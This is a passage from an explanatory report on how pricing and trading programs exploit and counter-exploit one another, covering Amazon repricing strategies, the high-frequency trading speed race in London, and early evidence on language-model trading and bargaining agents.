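| 0 | −7% | No change | +6 points |
| 5 | −9% | −1% | +10 points |
| 15 | −12% | −4% | +11 points |
| 30 | −14% | −6% | +10 points |
| 60 | −15% | −9% | +9 points |

Most of the gain in the seller's share lasted for two months, and the small decline after day 15 could be chance. But more time in the box doesn't necessarily mean more profit. For the roughly 4,000 offers on which Musolff had sales data, sales and profits fell after the software was turned on, although these sellers were unusual in other ways too.

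Undercutting works well against a seller who rarely changes price, but two undercutting programs drive each other's prices down to the lowest their owners allow. Repricing companies responded by adding "resetting" strategies, which regularly raise the price to encourage rivals to follow. Some reset when the price reaches a floor, others at a quiet time of night. SellerSnap offers a "Yo-Yo" rule, and one example in its interface raises the price to the maximum for 20 minutes every three hours.

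Resetting is a counter-exploiter in the sense used at the start of this report, because it exploits undercutting programs that follow a rival's price up as readily as down. Musolff found that when a seller adopted resetting in a market with fewer than six serious competitors, the competitors' prices and market prices both eventually rose by 11.4%.

Competitors' highest prices rose slowly. They had hardly moved after 30 days, and were about 3% higher after 60 days and 8% higher after 90. An undercutting program can follow a reset almost at once, so the software's reactions alone don't easily explain a delay of months. Some competitors may have had to change their price limits or adopt new software first.

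The effect on competitors was weaker and less clear when Musolff included more crowded markets. Many sellers there don't use repricing software, so they don't automatically follow a reset. Several undercutters can also block a cycle, because they keep following each other's low prices when the resetting seller raises its price.

### Prices that cycle between settled strategies

Musolff considers Maskin and Tirole's model a poor fit for Amazon. The firms in that model sometimes cut their prices straight to cost and choose at random when to raise them. The repricing interfaces that Musolff examined offer simpler choices, such as how far to undercut, what minimum and maximum price to set, and what to do when the price reaches the minimum. Musolff therefore models sellers as choosing a program and its limits and leaving every price to the program.

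A small example shows what difference this makes. Suppose a product costs nothing to supply, and customers buy 20 − *p* units at price *p*, all from the cheaper seller. A monopolist would charge 10 and earn 100 a turn. Two programs take turns to set prices:

- The undercutter always goes one below its rival.
- The resetter does the same, except that it jumps to 16 when it would otherwise have to charge 4 or less.

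After a reset, the undercutter charges 15, the resetter 14, and so on until the undercutter reaches 5. The resetter then jumps back to 16, and the undercutter sells at 5 for one more round before the cycle restarts. The lower of the two prices averages 9.6, close to the monopoly price. Together the sellers earn 89% of what a monopolist would. The undercutter earns more than the resetter because the resetter sells nothing while it waits for the undercutter to raise its price.

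The table gives the row seller's average profit per turn, rounded to the nearest whole number.

| | Against an undercutter | Against a resetter |
|---|---|---|
| Undercutter | 0 | 50 |
| Resetter | 38 | 0 |

Musolff proves that two undercutters end up pricing at cost, and that two resetters do too if their price steps are small enough. Either resetter can gain by leaving the cycle and holding its price just below the other's floor, so neither can keep its floor above cost.

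Each program therefore does best when the other kind is common. If sellers meet at random and both programs cost the same, the two earn equal profits when 57% of sellers undercut and 43% reset. A slowly adjusting population moves towards this mixture and stays near it. Prices then keep cycling in about half of the pairs, while the rest sell at cost. As with Zhang and Feng's advertisers, the cycling continues after the strategies settle.

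Musolff's model predicts that the average price over a cycle will be the monopoly price if profit falls equally fast above and below that price. In the model, prices can also fall while undercutting spreads and rise later, once resetting becomes common. An early fall in prices is therefore weak evidence that repricing software will benefit buyers in the long run.

Cycling was rare in the data, even though Musolff looked at products with at least one seller using repricing software. The test for a cycle required prices to fall in at least seven steps between peaks, with small allowances in later cycles, and the pattern to repeat at least four times. By this standard, products had exactly one cycling offer 1.49% of the time. Musolff made the test strict to avoid false alarms and accepted that it would miss many real cycles.

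A market without price cycles may still be uncompetitive. Musolff points out that two programs that match each other's prices may quickly settle at the monopoly price. Without reliable cost data, these stable high prices are hard to distinguish from competitive ones.

On Amazon, people did the exploiting and counter-exploiting. Sellers adopted undercutting because their rivals were slow, and repricing companies wrote resetting rules because undercutters had become common. The programs followed those rules without learning new ones. Brown and MacKay (2021), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, studied hourly prices at five large online retailers and found that the faster ones also appeared to set prices by rules based on their rivals' prices. But a program can react to a rival's price without having a model of the rival.

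### The race for speed in share trading

Share trading provides better evidence of escalation. If the price of futures on a share index jumps in Chicago, funds that track the index are briefly too cheap elsewhere. Fast traders rush to buy at the old price, a practice called latency arbitrage, while the sellers who offered it rush to cancel.

Most exchanges process orders one at a time in the order they arrive. Even if several firms with equally fast computers see the same news at once, only one firm's order can be first. A lead of a millionth of a second can win the trade, so each firm has a reason to pay for a slightly faster connection.

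Ordinary trading records leave out orders that failed, which makes the losers of these races invisible. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, obtained the complete messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange for the 350 shares in a leading British index. The data covered 43 days in 2015 and contained about 2.2 billion messages. They counted a race when:

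- at least two participants tried to act on the same share at the same price and on the same side of the market,
- at least one of them was trying to trade, and the others were trying to trade or cancel,
- at least one succeeded and at least one failed, and
- the second message arrived too soon to be a reaction to the first.

For the last condition, they added the time the exchange took to process the first message, typically about 150 millionths of a second, to the fastest observed reaction time of 29 millionths. They capped the total at 500 millionths. The firms in a race are therefore responding to the same news, not to each other. A firm wins by being faster and doesn't need to predict what any rival will do.

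Shares in the 100 largest companies had an average of 537 races a day per company. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. In about 4% of races, small random delays inside the exchange caused the message that arrived later to win. Six firms accounted for 82% of the wins and 87% of the losses, so even the fastest firms often lost to one another.

An average race was worth only about £2, but races made up about 22% of trading in these shares by value. Aquilina and colleagues estimate the total at stake at £60 million a year in Britain and about $5 billion a year in share markets worldwide. They extrapolated the worldwide figure from nine weeks of data from one exchange, and varying the definition of a race gives a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion.

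Traders who post offers charge everyone a little more to cover their losses in these races. Race profits were 0.0053% of the value of trading outside races, while the average cost of trading, measured by the gap between the trade price and the middle of the market, was just over 0.03%. Dividing the first figure by the second suggests that if the races disappeared, the cost of liquidity (the cost of trading immediately) would fall by an estimated 17%.

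A change in market rules could remove races to trade faster. In frequent batch auctions, an exchange collects orders for a short interval and then processes them together, so arriving slightly earlier within the interval no longer brings an advantage. Faster computers would still be useful for other purposes, but firms would have less reason to pay to be a millionth of a second faster.

The history of the race for speed fits a pattern of escalation. Aquilina and colleagues write that traders commonly measured speed in thousandths of a second a decade before their paper, but had since moved to millionths or even billionths. Firms have paid for microwave links, undersea cables, specialised hardware and space beside exchanges. Apart from random delays, the faster firm always wins, so an old, slow system doesn't become effective again, as it might in a cycle.

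However, the $5 billion is the value of the prizes, not the amount firms spend to win them. In the all-pay auction discussed earlier, equal rivals together spend the whole value of the prize on average, but unequal rivals spend less. The trading data don't show how close the leading firms' costs are, and they cover only 43 days of races, so they can't show how spending changed from year to year. The escalation comes from the people who keep paying to make the software faster, rather than from the software's own reactions to price changes, which happen within microseconds.

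### Language-model agents in real markets

Language-model agents could change strategy without a person rewriting their rules. They have already adapted to one another in simulated pricing and a laboratory asset market. In *Machine Spirits* (2026), advanced models switched from trading on an asset's underlying value to following trends when they interacted with trend-following agents.

The evidence from deployment is much thinner. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) describes two systems from the same laboratory. In the first, 3,505 agents running the language model Qwen3-235B traded real cryptocurrency for 21 days in February and March 2026. Each agent's user supplied its money, settings and strategy text. The second system began in June 2026, and most of its accounts traded with pretend money at live prices. Pretend trades don't move the market, so other traders can't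 adapt to them.

Agents have also bargained with one another over real goods. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, agents running the company's model Claude bought and sold employees' belongings without human intervention once trading began. ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI agent marketplace* (2026) reports that 69 employees each had a budget of $100 and that the agents made 186 deals worth more than $4,000. Each agent followed instructions based on an interview with its owner, so the deals are not evidence that agents learned one another's habits over time.

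Nobody appears to have published a record of deployed language-model agents learning to exploit one another, adapting to that exploitation and then being exploited by a new opponent. Profits alone could not establish such a cycle, because a trading agent can also make money when the market rises or when its owner improves its instructions. Researchers would need dated versions of the models and instructions on both sides, so that they could test old agents against new ones, and a record of every change that people made.
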